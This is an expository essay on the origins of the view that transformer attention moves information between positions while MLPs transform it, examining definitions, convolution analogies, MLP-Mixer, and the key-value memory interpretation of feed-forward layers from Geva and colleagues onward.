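# Origins of the view that attention moves information and MLPs transform it

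## The two sublayers of a transformer and what their definitions settle

The transformer is a neural network for processing sequences, mainly text, and almost every current large language model is a version of it. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced it for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two sublayers. One performs an operation called attention, and the other is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the simplest kind of feed-forward network.

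Explanations of the transformer often say that attention moves information between positions in a text and MLPs transform it in place. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, states the first half as "The fundamental action of attention heads is moving information." This account combines several claims. One follows from the definitions of the two sublayers, while the others depend on the weights learned in training or on what "moving" means.

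### Tokens, heads and MLPs

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token's position in the sequence, the model holds one vector, a list of $d$ numbers (512 in the base model of 2017). At the start this vector encodes only the token and its position. Each sublayer then computes an update for every position and adds it to the vector already there. Engineers call this addition a residual connection, and the running sum at each position later became known as the residual stream. At the end, a linear map turns a position's vector into scores for the next token.

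An attention sublayer consists of several heads working side by side, eight of them in the 2017 base model. Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$. One head computes

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j .$$

The model learns the four $W$ matrices in training. $W_Q$ turns the vector at position $i$ into a "query", $W_K$ turns the vector at position $j$ into a "key", and their dot product is a score for how well the two match. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights form the attention pattern $A$. The head then uses the weights to average the "values" $W_V x_j$, and $W_O$ maps the average back to $d$ numbers. Queries, keys and values have only $d_k = 64$ numbers each. In models that generate text, a mask sets the weight on every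 later position to zero, so position $i$ draws only on itself and earlier positions.

The MLP is shorter to write down:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x_i) = W_2 \max(0,\; W_1 x_i + b_1) + b_2 .$$

$W_1$ expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, the $\max$ replaces every negative number with zero, and $W_2$ reduces the result to 512 numbers. Without the $\max$, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single linear map.

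Over all heads together, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ have $d^2$ parameters (learned numbers) each, so attention has $4d^2$ per layer. The MLP's inner width is $4d$, so its two matrices have $4d^2$ parameters each, or $8d^2$ in total. For $d = 512$, attention has about 1.05 million parameters and the MLP about 2.1 million. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed to this ratio of one third to two thirds when they argued that researchers had studied attention a great deal but had hardly studied the larger sublayer.

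The ratio of MLP to attention parameters varies between models. Many recent models use a gated MLP with three matrices instead of two, as in the parameter count in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). Mixture-of-experts models have a much higher ratio because each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts. A router picks a few of them for each token. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 114.71 billion MLP parameters and 0.96 billion attention parameters for OpenAI's larger open-weight model of this kind, or about 120 to 1.

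Counting arithmetic gives a slightly different result from counting parameters. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) separates the arithmetic that applies fixed weight matrices to single positions from the arithmetic that combines positions, which has no parameters and grows with the length of the text. By the paper's formula, the second kind takes $n/12d$ times as much arithmetic per token as the first, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the context and $d$ is the model's width. For a model 1,600 numbers wide with a context of 1,024 tokens, that is about 5%. Even inside the attention sublayer, about 86% of the arithmetic in this example consists of multiplying single positions by fixed matrices. At ordinary widths and short contexts, then, most of an attention layer's arithmetic does not move information between positions, though at very long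 contexts most of it does.

### Four claims in one sentence

The common description contains, or usually travels with, four claims:

- Isolation: only attention lets one position affect another; an MLP cannot.
- Routing-only: attention moves information and does not otherwise transform it.
- Computation: the MLPs do the transforming.
- Storage: the MLPs hold the knowledge that the model learned in training.

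They differ in what could make them wrong, and for that it helps to keep four kinds of statement apart.

A *definition* stipulates what the model is. For example, an MLP takes one position's vector as its input by definition. An engineer could build a different model, but no experiment can refute the definition. An *algebraic identity* equates two ways of writing the same calculation. Vaswani and colleagues concatenate the results of all heads and multiply by one large output matrix, while the formula above gives each head its own $W_O$ and adds the results. Both give the same result for any weights, trained or random, as Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*

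An *empirical hypothesis* concerns the weights that training happens to produce, so a test could show it to be false. Geva and colleagues conjectured that each row of $W_1$ responds to a recognisable pattern in the text. They tested this on 160 rows of one model by having graduate students look for patterns in the 25 training passages that activated each row most strongly.

"Moving" is a figure of speech. When a head at position $i$ draws on position $j$, the vector at $j$ stays where it was. "Copying" would be closer but still loose, because position $i$ receives a re-encoded average. A figure of speech can be apt or misleading, but it isn't true or false until someone says exactly what it stands for.

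### Why an MLP cannot connect positions

The isolation claim follows from the definition in a few lines. Vaswani and colleagues specify that the MLP applies "to each position separately and identically". Call its function $f$. The sublayer receives $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and returns $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$. The vector $x_j$ does not occur in $f(x_i)$, and so

$$\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial x_j} = 0 \quad \text{for all } j \neq i .$$

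A change of any size to $x_j$ leaves the MLP's output at $i$ exactly the same.

The parts around the MLP also act on each position separately. The residual connection adds $x_i$ to $f(x_i)$. The normalisation step that accompanies each sublayer rescales each vector using its own mean and standard deviation, which is why Turner (2023), in *An Introduction to Transformers*, prefers to call it "token normalisation". The initial embedding lookup and the final linear map also handle one position at a time. Without its attention sublayers, a transformer would perform $n$ separate calculations, each predicting the next token from the current one and its place in the sequence.

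The same derivative for an attention head is not zero. Working it out from the formula above gives, for $j \neq i$,

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{head}(x)_i}{\partial x_j} = A_{ij}\, W_O W_V \left( I + \frac{(x_j - \bar{x}_i)\,(W_K^{\top} W_Q x_i)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} \right), \qquad \bar{x}_i = \sum_m A_{im}\, x_m .$$

The identity matrix $I$ gives the effect that the word "moving" suggests, in which a change at $j$ shows up at $i$, scaled by the attention weight. The other term exists because a change at $j$ also alters how well $j$ matches the query, which shifts the attention weights. Both terms are zero where $A_{ij} = 0$, as the mask guarantees for later positions. So attention is the only sublayer that *can* connect two positions, though whether a given head does so on a given text depends on its weights.

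Theorists have relied for years on the fact that the feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately. Yun and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it handles the vectors "without any interaction among them". *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?* (2023) uses this fact to argue that only attention can make a token's vector depend on the whole sentence, since tokens interact nowhere else.

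An MLP processes each position separately, but it can still respond to context because $x_i$ already contains information from other positions after the first attention sublayer. Some of the patterns that Geva and colleagues found concern whole phrases, such as a passage ending in a time range. Attention in later layers can also make what an MLP adds at position $j$ available to position $i$.

### What the definitions leave open

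The definition of attention, by contrast, does not limit it to moving information. Yun and colleagues note that a transformer given a single token reduces to an ordinary residual network. The softmax of one score is 1, so each head adds $W_O W_V x_1$ to the vector. Attention changes the vector even though there is no other position to move information from. This can matter in longer texts too, because a head can put its weight on the current position. Elhage and colleagues mention heads that attend mainly to the current token and may delete information there.

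An attention head would move information without changing it only if the product $W_O W_V$ (the "OV circuit" of the 2021 framework) were the identity matrix. No single head in the 2017 base model can meet this condition, because each head reduces a 512-dimensional vector to a 64-dimensional value and so discards at least 448 dimensions. Eight heads with the same attention pattern could together pass on a vector intact, but the definition doesn't require them to.

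The weights $A_{ij}$ are a further difficulty because they come from comparing the contents of two positions (the "QK circuit"), and comparing two things and acting on the result is computation in any ordinary sense. Vaswani and colleagues also acknowledge that averaging attention-weighted positions reduces "effective resolution", and they introduced multiple heads partly to counteract this.

Turner teaches the two-stage picture, in which one stage operates across the sequence and the other across the features, meaning the $d$ numbers within a vector. He concedes that the attention stage also does some processing across features, though with limited capacity. That seems a fair defence of the picture as a first approximation, because for a fixed attention pattern a head can only apply a linear map, whereas an MLP has a non-linear function and, in the standard design, twice as many parameters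 as the attention sublayer.

But the definitions only determine what each sublayer can do, not how a trained model uses it, so the claim that MLPs do the computation goes beyond the definitions. A model with $W_2$ and $b_2$ set to zero is still a transformer by definition, with MLPs that contribute nothing and attention doing whatever computation there is. Elhage and colleagues studied models with no MLPs, and even their one-layer models adjust the prediction of the next token according to earlier ones. Researchers have to measure how a full-sized trained model divides the work between attention and MLPs.

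The definitions also leave open whether MLPs store knowledge. MLPs hold two thirds of the parameters, or 98% in gpt-oss-120b, which is a lot of room for knowledge, but the number of parameters is poor evidence of what they contain. Attention's $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned weights too, so they could also store knowledge. An appendix in a version of the 2017 paper likened the MLP to attention over stored parameters, but a similarity between two formulas doesn't show what the parameters encode.

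### The comparison the designers made

Vaswani and colleagues drew their comparisons for the two sublayers from convolution, then the standard operation in image recognition. They did not present one sublayer as moving information and the other as transforming it.

A convolutional network keeps a list of numbers, called channels, at each place in an image. To compute a new channel at one place, a convolution takes a weighted sum of all the channels at several neighbouring places. The number of places in the sum is the kernel size. With a kernel size of 1, the convolution only recombines the channels at a single place. Vaswani and colleagues could therefore describe the MLP as two convolutions with kernel size 1, which implies that the MLP processes each position in isolation.

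A *separable* convolution has two steps. The depthwise step mixes neighbouring places within each channel, using $kc$ weights, and the pointwise step mixes channels at each place, using $c^2$ weights. With $c = 1{,}000$ channels and a kernel size of $k = 3$, the total drops from 3 million weights to just over 1 million. According to *Xception* (Chollet, 2016), which Vaswani and colleagues cite for the technique, Laurent Sifre developed it as an intern at Google Brain in 2013.

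Chollet stated explicitly that the split rests on the hypothesis that a network can process patterns across space and patterns across channels entirely separately without performing worse. He tested this by building an image classifier out of separable convolutions and comparing it with Inception V3, an established network of nearly the same size. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of image, his network ranked the correct label first 79.0% of the time, compared with 78.2% for Inception V3. The gain was small, but the hypothesis was only that the split would not reduce performance.

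The idea reached language processing in June 2017, the same month as the transformer, and partly through the same people. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez co-wrote both *Attention Is All You Need* and, with Chollet, *Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), which described the split as "a spatial feature learning step, and a channel combination step". In its experiments, switching from ordinary to separable convolutions cut the parameters outside the word embeddings from 230 million to 112 million, while accuracy per token rose from 62.4% to 63.9%.

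The split between positions and channels is older than the transformer, and the transformer's designers knew it well. "Attention Is All You Need" makes a narrower claim about its own model, concerning only computational complexity. A separable convolution with kernel size $k$ over $n$ positions of width $d$ has complexity $O(knd + nd^2)$. When the kernel covers the whole sequence, $k = n$, this becomes $O(n^2d + nd^2)$, which the paper equates with the combined complexity of an attention layer ($n^2d$) and an MLP ($nd^2$).

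The match seems to assign mixing across positions to attention and mixing across channels to the MLP only because the paper's entry for attention leaves out the four weight matrices, which also take $O(nd^2)$ operations. The sum is still right, since big-O notation ignores constant factors. But the omitted term is the part of attention that recombines channels, which the routing-only claim also leaves out. Equal complexity also doesn't make convolution and attention behave alike, because a trained convolution applies the same mixing weights to every text, while an attention head computes new ones each time.

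### An MLP that does connect positions

If isolation came from being an MLP, no MLP could carry information from one place to another. Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021), in *MLP-Mixer*, built an image classifier in which MLPs do just that. They cut an image into patches and arranged the data as a table $X$ with one row per patch and one column per channel. Each layer contains two MLPs. The channel-mixing MLP works along the rows, one patch at a time, like the MLP in a transformer. The token-mixing MLP works down the columns:

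$$U_{:,c} = X_{:,c} + W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(X)_{:,c}\big).$$

This has the same form as the transformer's MLP, with two matrices and a non-linear function $\sigma$ between them (and no bias terms). But it takes the value of channel $c$ at *every* patch as input, instead of being applied to each position separately, so changing one patch can change the output at all the others.

| Operation | Mixes places | Mixes channels | Mixing weights depend on the input |
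|---|---|---|---|
| Depthwise convolution | yes, within a window | no | no |
| Pointwise convolution | no | yes | no |
| Token-mixing MLP | yes | no | no |
| Channel-mixing MLP | no | yes | no |
| Transformer MLP | no | yes | no |
| Attention head | yes | yes | yes |

Tolstikhin and colleagues observe that self-attention layers can mix features both within a location and between locations, while the MLP blocks mix only within one. They therefore wanted a design that cleanly separates the two kinds of mixing. Their largest model reached 87.94% on ImageNet after training on 300 million other images, against 88.55% for a comparable transformer, and ran about two and a half times as fast. The gap was wider with less data. A smaller Mixer trained on ImageNet alone scored 76.4%, about three points below its transformer counterpart. Fixed mixing weights also tie the network to a fixed number of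 patches, which would be awkward for text.

Language models have since started to break isolation as well. Standard mixture-of-experts layers preserve it, because a token's own vector determines its experts in the formula that Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) give in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*. In a variant called expert choice, each expert picks a fixed quota of tokens instead. A token's treatment then depends on which other tokens compete for the same places, including later ones, so information leaks backwards through the text. Wang and colleagues calculate that nine such layers, with 16 experts and two per token on average, can leak about 50 bits to each token, enough to identify the next one.

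Other designers connect positions outside attention on purpose. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, starts from the isolation claim, that a transformer "moves information between tokens only through attention". He treats this as a defect when only the previous word or two matter. His Canon layer adds to each vector a learned weighted sum of the vectors at that position and the three before it. He inserts it at four points in each transformer layer, one of them inside the MLP, which increases the parameter count by at most 0.15%. In models with 8 billion parameters, the full recipe (which also changes how attention encodes position) raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 60.6 to 62.4.

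At least two much larger models of 2026 have adopted short convolutions of this kind. One is Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model from Thinking Machines. According to the documentation of vLLM, a program for running language models, each of Inkling's layers applies four convolutions with a window of four tokens, and one of them acts on the output of the experts. Each expert is still an ordinary MLP that takes one position at a time, but what the experts' sublayer adds to the residual stream at each position also depends on the three positions before it.

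## Feed-forward layers described as key-value memories, 2015 to 2022

Isolation limits what an MLP can do, but it leaves open what a trained MLP does with the one vector it receives. The best-known answer is that the MLP works as a key-value memory, comparing the vector with stored keys and returning the values whose keys match. The claim that MLPs store knowledge owes much to this answer, which began as a remark that two formulas were similar. In the first of the models behind it, however, the memory held the text the model was reading, not learned knowledge.

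### Memories that held the text

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, built a network that answers questions about very short stories. In one of them Sam walks into the kitchen, picks up an apple, walks into the bedroom and drops the apple, and the question is where the apple is. The network turns sentence $i$ into two vectors, $m_i$ for matching and $c_i$ for output, and turns the question into a vector $u$. It then computes

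$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i(u \cdot m_i), \qquad o = \sum_i p_i\, c_i, \qquad u_{\text{new}} = u + o .$$

The new vector is the question for another round, or "hop", so the network can use one sentence to find another. On a task where the answer depends on two sentences, a network with one hop got 62.0% of the questions wrong, compared with 14.0% for a network with three hops.

These are the steps of an attention head, including adding the result to a running vector. The memory holds the sentences of the current story, up to the latest 50. Training determines how the network encodes and compares sentences, but the entries are discarded when the next story begins.

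Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016), in *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*, gave the two vectors different contents. For an entry in a film database, the key might be "Blade Runner, directed by" and the value "Ridley Scott". The key only has to resemble the question and the value the answer. With a film database as its memory, this network answered 93.9% of test questions correctly, compared with 78.5% for the older design. With Wikipedia articles instead, the scores were 76.2% and 69.9%.

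The term "memory" was close to literal for systems in which an engineer put each fact into a slot and could read it back or replace it. In an MLP, training adjusts the entries until the model predicts well, and only an experiment can show whether a single entry holds anything a person would recognise.

### The same formula with learned keys

In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues noticed that feed-forward layers resemble attention. The third version of their paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, has an appendix on this titled "Two Feed-Forward Layers = Attention over Parameters" (the two "layers" are the MLP's two matrices). Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace the view of the MLP as a memory to this appendix.

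To see the likeness, write the vector $x$ as a row, leave out the biases, and call the rows of the MLP's first matrix keys ($K$) and the columns of its second matrix values (the rows of $V$). The MLP and a memory with learned entries are then

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V, \qquad \mathrm{MN}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(xK^{\top})\,V ,$$

where $f$ is the $\max$ from the MLP's definition, known as ReLU. Both compare $x$ with every key by a dot product, turn the scores into coefficients, and add up the values in those proportions. They differ only in how they turn scores into coefficients. Take the keys $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,-1)$:

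| Input $x$ | Scores | ReLU coefficients | Softmax weights (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 1)$ | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 |
| $(4, 2)$ | 4, 2, 2 | 4, 2, 2 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 |
| $(-2, -1)$ | −2, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.16, 0.42, 0.42 |

The softmax weights always add up to 1, so the memory returns an output even for the third input, which matches no key and for which the MLP returns nothing. Adding a key also lowers the softmax weights of the others. For the input $(2,1)$, a fourth key $(1,1)$ would score 3 and reduce the first key's weight from 0.58 to 0.22, while the first three ReLU coefficients would stay at 2, 1 and 1.

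A feed-forward layer can be written as a sum over keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, because the identity $\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$ holds for any weights. The layer closely resembles a softmax memory but is not equivalent to one. The claim that its entries are memories *of* something is an empirical hypothesis that neither this formula nor the one for softmax memory supports.

Vaswani and colleagues tested how much the difference between the formulas matters for performance by replacing the MLPs in their translation model with attention over learned keys and values. Two versions scored 25.5 and 25.9 on BLEU, a measure of agreement with human translations, against 25.8 for the base model. Halving the inner width of the ordinary MLP lowered the score by 0.4 points. The two designs therefore performed about equally well, but a translation score doesn't measure what the learned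 keys and values contain.

### One layer in place of two

Two years later, in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019), Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues removed the MLP and moved its parameters into the attention sublayer. They argued that the whole transformer layer is best regarded as "a single mechanism that gathers information from the context and transforms it". This description includes both functions named in the later view, but does not divide them between the sublayers.

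In their "all-attention" layer, each head has $N$ extra pairs of key and value vectors, which are learned parameters and stay the same for every text. The head appends them to the keys and values that it computes from the text:

$$[\,W_K x_1, \dots, W_K x_T,\; k_1, \dots, k_N\,], \qquad [\,W_V x_1, \dots, W_V x_T,\; v_1, \dots, v_N\,] .$$

A single softmax then spreads the attention weight over all $T + N$ entries. The largest models had 36 layers with eight heads each and $N = 2{,}048$. About two thirds of their 114 million parameters were in these "persistent vectors", the same share that MLPs have in a standard transformer.

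| Test (lower is better) | All-attention | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| enwik8, small | 1.01 (39M parameters) | 1.02 (39M) |
| enwik8, large | 0.98 (114M) | 0.98 (209M) |
| text8, small | 1.11 (38M) | 1.11 (38M) |
| text8, large | 1.08 (114M) | 1.07 (209M) |
| WikiText-103 | 20.6 (133M) | 24.0 (151M) |

The first four rows give bits per character on Wikipedia text, and the comparison model is a standard transformer whose heads also learn how far back to attend. The last row gives perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word. Its comparison model, Transformer-XL, doesn't learn its attention span, so the gap has more than one possible cause. The character-level results are the fairer test. They are close to a tie, although the large models tested have far fewer parameters than the ones they are compared with.

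Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tested variants of the design. With $N = 0$, the model is a transformer without MLPs, and it performed poorly. It also had only 38 million parameters, so the poor performance could be due to the missing stored entries, the smaller model size, or both. Another variant kept the two sublayers separate and replaced the MLP's ReLU with a softmax. It did worse than the merged layer, so the softmax alone doesn't explain the merged layer's good scores.

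Merging the sublayers means that a head no longer uses its persistent vectors in isolation from the rest of the text. One softmax covers both the persistent vectors and every visible position, so a strong match elsewhere in the text reduces what the head takes from the persistent vectors. A variant with a separate softmax for each restores isolation for the persistent vectors, but it performed worse than the shared softmax.

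The 2019 experiments show that a transformer can do without a separate MLP if it has something of the same size and similar form. Sukhbaatar and colleagues intended the persistent vectors to capture information that does not depend on the immediate context, such as general knowledge about the task, but they didn't examine what the vectors had learned.

### Looking for the memories in a trained model

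Geva and colleagues took up that question in 2020 for an ordinary transformer. They credit the idea of a neural memory to the 2015 network, but they write its keys and values as parameter matrices, as in the 2017 and 2019 version. Their model had 16 layers and 247 million parameters and was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million tokens. Each layer's MLP has 4,096 keys, for a total of 65,536, and they sampled ten keys per layer at random.

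For each of these 160 keys, a graduate student looked for patterns in the 25 prefixes from the training text that activated the key most strongly. A prefix is a sentence cut off after any one of its words. The student labelled every pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25 prefixes as "shallow" (a repeated word or phrase) or "semantic" (a repeated topic).

The students found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6 per key. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common from layer 10 upwards. A key in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to passages about television shows. One key in layer 5 had both a shallow and a semantic pattern. Most of its prefixes ended in the word "press", as in a player pressing a button or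 a coach meeting the press, and a few concerned the news media.

Geva and colleagues checked the trend with 1,600 keys by deleting a word from each of the 50 prefixes that activated a key most strongly and measuring the key's coefficient again. Deleting the last word changed the coefficient more than deleting the first, though less so in the upper layers, as one would expect if upper keys depend less on exact wording.

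The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the model's output matrix, as if it were the final vector at a position, and took the highest-scoring word as the value's prediction. (Interpretability researchers call this projection the logit lens when they apply it to the residual stream.) They compared that word with the one that followed the prefix that activated the corresponding key most strongly. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never agreed. From layer 11 the agreement rose to a maximum of 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary.

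That is nearly 10,000 times the chance rate, but chance is a weak baseline. A value that always favoured "the" would be right about one time in twenty in ordinary English, whatever its key responds to. Pairing each value with another key's prefix would have been a stricter comparison. Some individual values still clearly matched their keys, such as one in layer 15 that favoured "part", the word that followed 92% of the 50 prefixes that most strongly activated its key. Of the 100 values with the most confident predictions, 97 were in layers 11 to 16, and 46 correctly predicted the next word for at least one of their keys' top 50 prefixes.

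Geva and colleagues then asked how the entries combine, using 4,000 passages from outside the training text. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's keys, so the layer combined hundreds of values at once. In every layer, the MLP output's top prediction differed from that of every individual value in at least 68% of cases. When a value did match the output, often the predicted word was very common, such as "the" or "of", or the passage was shorter than five tokens.

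Their title presents the memory reading as a fact, but in the body of the paper they mark much of it as conjecture or assumption:

| Statement | How Geva and colleagues put it | Their evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP has the form of a neural memory without the softmax | a comparison of formulas | algebra |
| Each key captures a pattern in the text | conjecture | patterns for all 160 keys |
| Each value represents the words that follow the pattern | conjecture | weak agreement from layer 11, almost none below |
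| The patterns come from the training examples | assumption | none |
| All layers use the same vector space as the output | an assumption they call naive | doubtful for lower layers |
| Single entries "cache" very common patterns | a suggestion | common words and short passages |
| The MLP may "veto" the leading candidate | a possible conjecture | how predictions change within a layer |
| The findings hold for other transformers | an expectation | none, left to future work |

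If an average prefix activates at least 10% of the keys, as the paper's numbers indicate, then an average key is active on at least 10% of prefixes, or roughly ten million in a training set of this size. The students read only the 25 prefixes that activated each key most strongly, so their labels describe what drives a key to its maximum, which may differ from what it responds to the rest of the time. The study also didn't have the students label random directions as a control, and with one reader per key it couldn't measure whether two readers would find the same patterns.

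The links between keys, patterns and predictions are also correlational. The deletion test changed the input and measured a coefficient inside the model, but Geva and colleagues didn't switch off a key or edit a value to see whether the prediction changed. They therefore left open whether the model depends on those keys and values for those patterns.

### From next words to concepts

Some of these gaps closed two years later. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, dropped the requirement that a value should predict the next word and looked at the 30 words it favours most. Their reasoning starts from the fact that the MLP's output is a sum. If $e_w$ is the output vector for the word $w$, adding one weighted value $m_i v_i$ to the position's vector $x$ gives

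$$p(w) \;\propto\; \exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp(e_w \cdot m_i v_i) .$$

Each value therefore multiplies the weight of every word in the vocabulary by some factor before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A word with $e_w \cdot m_i v_i = 1$ has its weight multiplied by about 2.7. This description is exact for the last layer if one ignores normalisation. For earlier layers, it describes the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer.

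Graduate students again looked for patterns, this time of at least four words among each value's top 30. They labelled 160 values from the 2020 model and 120 from GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The top words for one GPT-2 value included "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi". This study used random vectors with similar statistics as a control. In the 2020 model, 55.1% of the values' top words belonged to some concept, compared with 22.7% for the random vectors. In GPT-2 the shares were 37% and 16%.

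The concepts appeared in all layers, including the lower ones, where the 2020 study had found almost no agreement between values and next words. A value in a low layer may favour a group of related words without predicting the next word. But the control also shows that people readily find patterns in a list of words, and well over half of GPT-2's top words did not fit any concept.

Single values were also easier to interpret than their sum, which is what the MLP adds to the residual stream. Excluding concepts made up of punctuation and very common words, only 19.7% of the top words for whole MLP outputs fitted a concept in the 2020 model, and 11.8% in GPT-2. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that values may take on new meanings in combination, in which case a catalogue of single values would miss part of what the MLP does.

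The 2022 results suggest that MLPs change the leading word mostly by pushing other words up, rather than by a "veto" of the leading word. In 2,000 passages, Geva and colleagues compared words that an MLP had lifted to the top of the ranking with words that had just lost the top place. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the ten strongest values gave the rising words a mean score of 1.3, with a maximum of 8.5, and the displaced words a mean of 0.1. In the last few layers, however, a small group of values also pushes leading words down strongly.

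The 2022 study, unlike the earlier one, included an intervention. Geva and colleagues picked ten GPT-2 values that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and held their coefficients at 3 for every token. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Another ten values, selected using an automatic toxicity grader, reduced the share only to 52.7%.

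This is causal evidence that values can steer the output in the direction their top words suggest. But Geva and colleagues bypassed the keys by setting the coefficients by hand, so the experiment doesn't show when the model would activate a value. The key-value memory interpretation depends on both when keys activate values and what those values then do.

### How readable the entries are by later standards

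By 2025 many researchers looking for interpretable parts of a model trained sparse autoencoders instead of examining the MLP itself. These are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands, in the hope that each direction has one meaning. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) pointed out that an MLP already has this form, and evaluated both on the same benchmark.

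One of the tests measures how well a language model can describe a feature in words and then predict from the description where the feature will be active. In a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, the autoencoder scored 0.782 and the plain MLP 0.710. Keeping only the MLP's ten largest coefficients raised its score to 0.772. An MLP with random, untrained weights scored 0.679. By this measure, the plain MLP's entries are only a little easier to describe than random ones, which may reflect a weakness in the measure as well as in the MLP. The autoencoder separated correlated features such as gender and profession clearly better (0.170 against 0.041), although Ye and colleagues warn that this score is unstable.

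One of them also read the ten strongest passages for 50 features of each kind, without knowing which method had produced each feature, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the 50 MLP features and 35 of the 50 autoencoder features. In 2020 the students had found a pattern for every key. The two results are compatible, because a student in 2020 needed only three of 25 passages to have something in common, and the models differ. But a reader who knows only the 2020 result would expect far more of an MLP's entries to make sense.

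Gemma-2-2B's MLP is also structured less like a memory, because it is gated. Each value's coefficient is the product of two comparisons with the input, one of which can be positive or negative, so the MLP can subtract a value as well as add it. The size of the coefficient also no longer measures how well the input matches a single key. Ye and colleagues still treat each product as the coefficient of a memory entry, which is algebraically valid.

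### Storing and computing

If an MLP is attention over fixed keys, both sublayers perform lookups. An attention head computes its keys and values from the current text, while an MLP's are stored in its parameters, which are learned in training. It is reasonable to distinguish the sublayers by where their keys and values come from, but this is different from saying that attention moves information and MLPs transform it.

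Nor does the form of a memory show which sublayer stores knowledge. Irie and colleagues demonstrate that the same form fits every linear layer trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce errors. At step $t$, training changes a weight matrix by the product of an error signal $e_t$ and the input $x_t$ that the layer received. After all the steps,

$$W x = W_0\, x + \sum_t e_t\,(x_t \cdot x) ,$$

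where $W_0$ is the matrix before training. The keys are the inputs that the layer saw in training, and the values are the error signals. This identity, which goes back to work from 1964, applies to attention's query, key and value matrices just as it does to the MLP's. If having this form were enough to make something a store of knowledge, attention would be one too.

Irie and colleagues also give an example of stored information that is of little use. They trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and then on images of clothing. Its accuracy on the digits fell from 97% to 45%. Every digit image from the first phase still has its own term in the sum, but the terms from the clothing images interfere with the digit terms.

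The form doesn't separate storing from computing either. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, and that an MLP should return 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Both of these do the job:

$$\max(0,\, a-b) + \max(0,\, b-a), \qquad \max(0,\, a+b) - 2\max(0,\, a+b-1) .$$

The expression on the left is a lookup table. Its first key responds only to $a=1, b=0$, its second only to $a=0, b=1$, and each has the right answer, 1, as its value. The expression on the right is a calculation. Both of its keys respond most strongly to $a=b=1$, where the right answer is 0, but their values are 1 and −2. Adding these values, weighted by the keys' responses, gives the answer ($2 \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot 2 = 0$). Geva and colleagues (2020) compared the input that most strongly activates each key with that key's value. Applying this method would show how the lookup table works, but would show no agreement between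 inputs and values in the calculation.

Geva and colleagues found that in layers 1 to 10, keys had clear patterns but values didn't match the next word. This could therefore mean that these MLPs compute intermediate results or, as the researchers suggest, that the lower layers encode words differently from the output layer. The 68% figure is also ambiguous. In these cases, none of the layer's values ranked its prediction first, which could be a sign of computation or the result of adding the values together. If one value scores "cat" 5, "dog" 4 and "cow" 0, and another scores them 0, 4 and 5, the sum favours "dog", which neither value ranked first.

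In 2020, Geva and colleagues reasoned that if a model only looked up values and added them, all its layers should share a single vector space. But the values became readable only in the upper layers, so they suspected that the space might change between layers, and that any change might come from MLPs and attention interacting. Their study, the one most often cited for the view of MLPs as memories, therefore gives little support to the claim that MLPs do the transforming on their own.

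By 2022, descriptions of what MLPs store had become broader. Geva and colleagues begin their second paper by saying that recent work had shown MLPs to act as memories that encode factual and linguistic knowledge, and they cite three papers for this, including their own from 2020. But the 2020 study was about phrases, topics and next words, and didn't test whether the model knew any fact or whether an MLP stored it. To find out, researchers had to interfere with MLPs while a model was recalling a fact.

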